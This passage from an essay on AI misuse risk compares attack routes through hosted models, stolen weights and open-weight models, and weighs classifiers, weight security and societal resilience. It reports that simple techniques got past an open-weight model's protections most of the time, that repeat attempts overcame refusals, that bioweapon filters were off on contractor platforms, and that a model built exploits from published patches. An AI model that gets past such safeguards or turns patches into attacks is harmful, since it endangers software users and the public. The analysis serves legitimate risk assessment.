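| Better tamper resistance | 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.003 |
| All three | 0.0001 | 0.0003 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.0003 |

The better classifier doesn't affect an attacker who picks the easiest route. An attacker who tries all three, with independent chances of success, succeeds 90.1% of the time with either classifier. Until an open-weight model catches up, theft is the easiest route in this example, so money is best spent on weight security.

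Tamper resistance is the only improvement in the table that makes the open-weight route harder, but the open-weight model usually belongs to a different developer from the hosted one. A company that makes its own hosted model harder to alter lowers only the theft figure. The open-weight figure stays at 0.9 until the other developer does the same. The company does have some indirect influence, because stopping distillation could delay the open-weight model.

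The routes are also less separate than they appear in the table, because if one thief posts the weights online, everyone else can use the stolen model as easily as an open-weight one. Each kind of attacker needs its own row of figures, since a government is far more likely than a novice to succeed at theft.

The best reason to keep a good classifier is that real attackers don't always find the easiest route. Suppose 80% of them try only the popular hosted model, where the chance of success is 0.001, and the rest use the open-weight one, where it is 0.9. Their average chance of success is 0.8 × 0.001 + 0.2 × 0.9, or about 18%. If the provider switched off its classifiers and the chance of success on the hosted model rose to 0.5, the average would be 58%. Making the classifier ten times better would leave the average at about 18%.

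The same example shows why marginal risk can mislead. If a freely available model is as good as the unprotected assistant in the earlier calculation, the expected number of successful attacks is 0.72 a year whether or not the developer releases its hosted model. The developer can then truthfully report a marginal risk of zero, even though the expected number of attacks is nine times what it was before such models existed. Reporting both marginal and overall risk, as Anthropic does, avoids this problem.

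### When the open-weight route matters

The open-weight route is dangerous only once an open-weight model has the ability in question. In general ability, open-weight models now trail proprietary ones by a few months. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, looked up when a publicly available proprietary model first reached each open-weight model's score on a common index. On 3 December, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. The research group Epoch AI, using its own index, found an average lag of four months between January and May 2026.

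Overall scores are a poor guide to any particular dangerous skill. Of these skills, hacking has the best evidence. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), put leading open-weight models 4 to 7 months behind the frontier, compared with 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which came out four months before it. CAISI also found GLM-5.2's cyber abilities comparable to those of Opus 4.6. On simulated attacks against whole networks, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, which came out almost seven months before it.

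AISI treated the network results as weaker evidence because it had fewer of these tests and couldn't tell whether a model had stalled because of weak hacking skills or weak long-term planning. It also warned that the July result did not indicate whether open-weight models would match the large jumps that two hosted models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, had made in April.

GLM-5.3 followed in August. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that, like Mythos Preview, it was strong at building complete attacks by itself. They work at Anthropic, a competitor, but independent testing also puts the model close behind the leading models. Barry's October analysis for Epoch AI, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, ranked it the best open-weight model at hacking. A gap of 6-7 months is at the long end of AISI's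 range, but Epoch AI and AISI used different tests, so it is not good evidence that the gap has widened again.

The invented figure of 0.9 for the open-weight route also looks realistic for hacking. Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's protections between 64% and 100% of the time, but none of these techniques worked on the protected Claude models they tested. DeepSeek V4-Pro refused some of AISI's tasks, but a few repeat attempts were enough to get past the refusals. The open-weight route is also cheap. A long run on one of AISI's simulated networks cost about $85 with either Claude model, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

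For hacking, then, a provider can expect its access controls and weight security to be the main barriers for roughly the first four to seven months after a new ability appears in a hosted model. If the model stays in service for a year, the open-weight route may be the easiest for about half that time or more. Raschka notes that laboratories may reach a given level of ability privately before they release a model that has it, which would give them longer to prepare.

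The delay may be different for biological weapons. AISI tested only cyber abilities and says that its results can't support inferences about others. Open-weight developers might fall further behind in biology if they filter it out of their training data, or catch up sooner if they don't. A developer needs a separate estimate of the gap for each danger, and general indexes are a poor substitute.

### Ranges instead of single guesses

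The three-route calculation is easy to criticize because its numbers are guesses. Clymer and colleagues call their own calculation a "toy model" with highly uncertain inputs, and the probability of theft is even harder to estimate. The National Academies had similar doubts about estimating probabilities for nuclear proliferators. Multiplying guesses can also make the result look more precise than it is.

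An assessor can instead report a profile of each route, with a range for its chance of success. These ranges are also invented.

| Route | Single estimate | Range | Main reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted model | 0.001 | 0.0001–0.02 | Layers may share a weakness that testers haven't found |
| Stolen weights | 0.009 | 0.0005–0.1 | The public record of thefts is very thin |
| Open-weight model | 0.9 | 0.6–1 | It may be worse than the hosted model at the particular task |

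The open-weight route is the easiest whichever values are right, because its lowest figure is six times the highest figure for theft. The ranges for the hosted model and theft overlap, so the assessor can't say which is easier and would be wrong to spend the whole budget on one of them.

A fuller profile would also give the time, money and skill each route takes, and the chance that the attacker is detected. An attacker who uses a hosted model risks a ban or a report to the police, while one who runs an open-weight model at home does not. A single probability leaves out this difference, which could easily decide which route a cautious attacker prefers.

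Ranges don't help when an assessor has left a route off the list. From May 2025 until April 2026, Anthropic's classifiers against biological weapons did not run on any traffic through the platforms where contractors rate its models, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. About 50,000 people had access, and they generated around 133 million exchanges. These figures don't show that anyone misused the access. Tests of the public product, however good, would not have found this route, because the classifiers were working there. An assessor should start by listing every place where the model runs, including those meant only for staff and contractors, and check which layers are switched on in each.

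### The case for spending on resilience

Helen Toner's *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, a reply to *Superintelligence Strategy*, argues that if attackers will soon be able to download a capability anyway, it may be better to spend money on making society harder to hurt. Although the cost of training the best model keeps rising, the cost of matching any given level of ability falls quickly after somebody first reaches it. Misuse depends on a fixed level of ability, such as being able to help a novice attack a power grid. As the cost of reaching that level falls, a policy of keeping it from everyone has to control more and more people.

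Toner compares this to a world in which a bomb needs less and less uranium every year. Inspectors could watch the enrichment plants at first, but eventually they would have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. Nuclear technology has not developed this way, which is partly why controls on material have worked as well as they have.

Toner proposes treating the time before a capability spreads as an "adaptation buffer". Governments and companies would use it to help operators of power and water systems improve their security, to screen orders for synthetic DNA, and to prepare vaccines and stocks of protective equipment. Toner offers these as illustrations, not expert recommendations. She supports delaying open releases of new capabilities to lengthen the buffer, and she wants better forecasts of which capabilities are coming.

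In the safety case, resilience lowers either *D*, the damage from a successful attack, or the chance that an attacker who has the model's help succeeds. Clymer and colleagues leave resilience measures out of their argument but note that their formula can include them. These measures have the advantage of working on every attack route. Suppose a successful attack does 100 units of damage and an attacker has a 0.9 chance of getting the capability and using it, so the expected damage is 90. If the attacker uses an open-weight model, a classifier that is ten times better leaves the expected damage at 90, while a measure that halves the damage from a successful attack lowers it to 45.

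There is some evidence that defenders can use the buffer. Anthropic first gave Mythos Preview only to selected defenders, who found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before similar models were available to attackers, according to Fasano and colleagues. But finding a flaw doesn't protect users until they receive the repair. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, had GLM-5.3 study repairs to the Firefox browser that Mozilla had published but not yet delivered to users. The model worked out the flaws from the repairs and built working attacks on six releases, with about $1,000 of computing per attack. Delivering updates faster would close the gap between publishing a repair and delivering it, which no change to a hosted model's classifier would do.

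Barriers such as guardrails and limits on access give defenders time to secure computer systems. If Anthropic had published the weights of Mythos Preview in April, attackers would have had the model on the same day as defenders. A July 2026 column in Lawfare therefore goes too far in calling the effort to keep dangerous models from bad actors an "unwinnable battle" and recommending that governments put less effort into guardrails and export bans and more into securing computer systems. Özcan and colleagues would combine the two approaches by allowing open release only for models whose developers can show that the risks are manageable, and by investing public money in preparedness.

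Toner accepts that the buffer may be too short, especially if several dangerous capabilities arrive together. Four to seven months is enough to repair many software flaws, but a hospital may take years to replace old equipment, and a new vaccine has to go through trials and manufacture. Resilience therefore works better against some kinds of attack than others. Where defences take years to build, governments have to start building them before any model has the capability, and a few months of delay from access controls, weight security or tamper resistance matter more.
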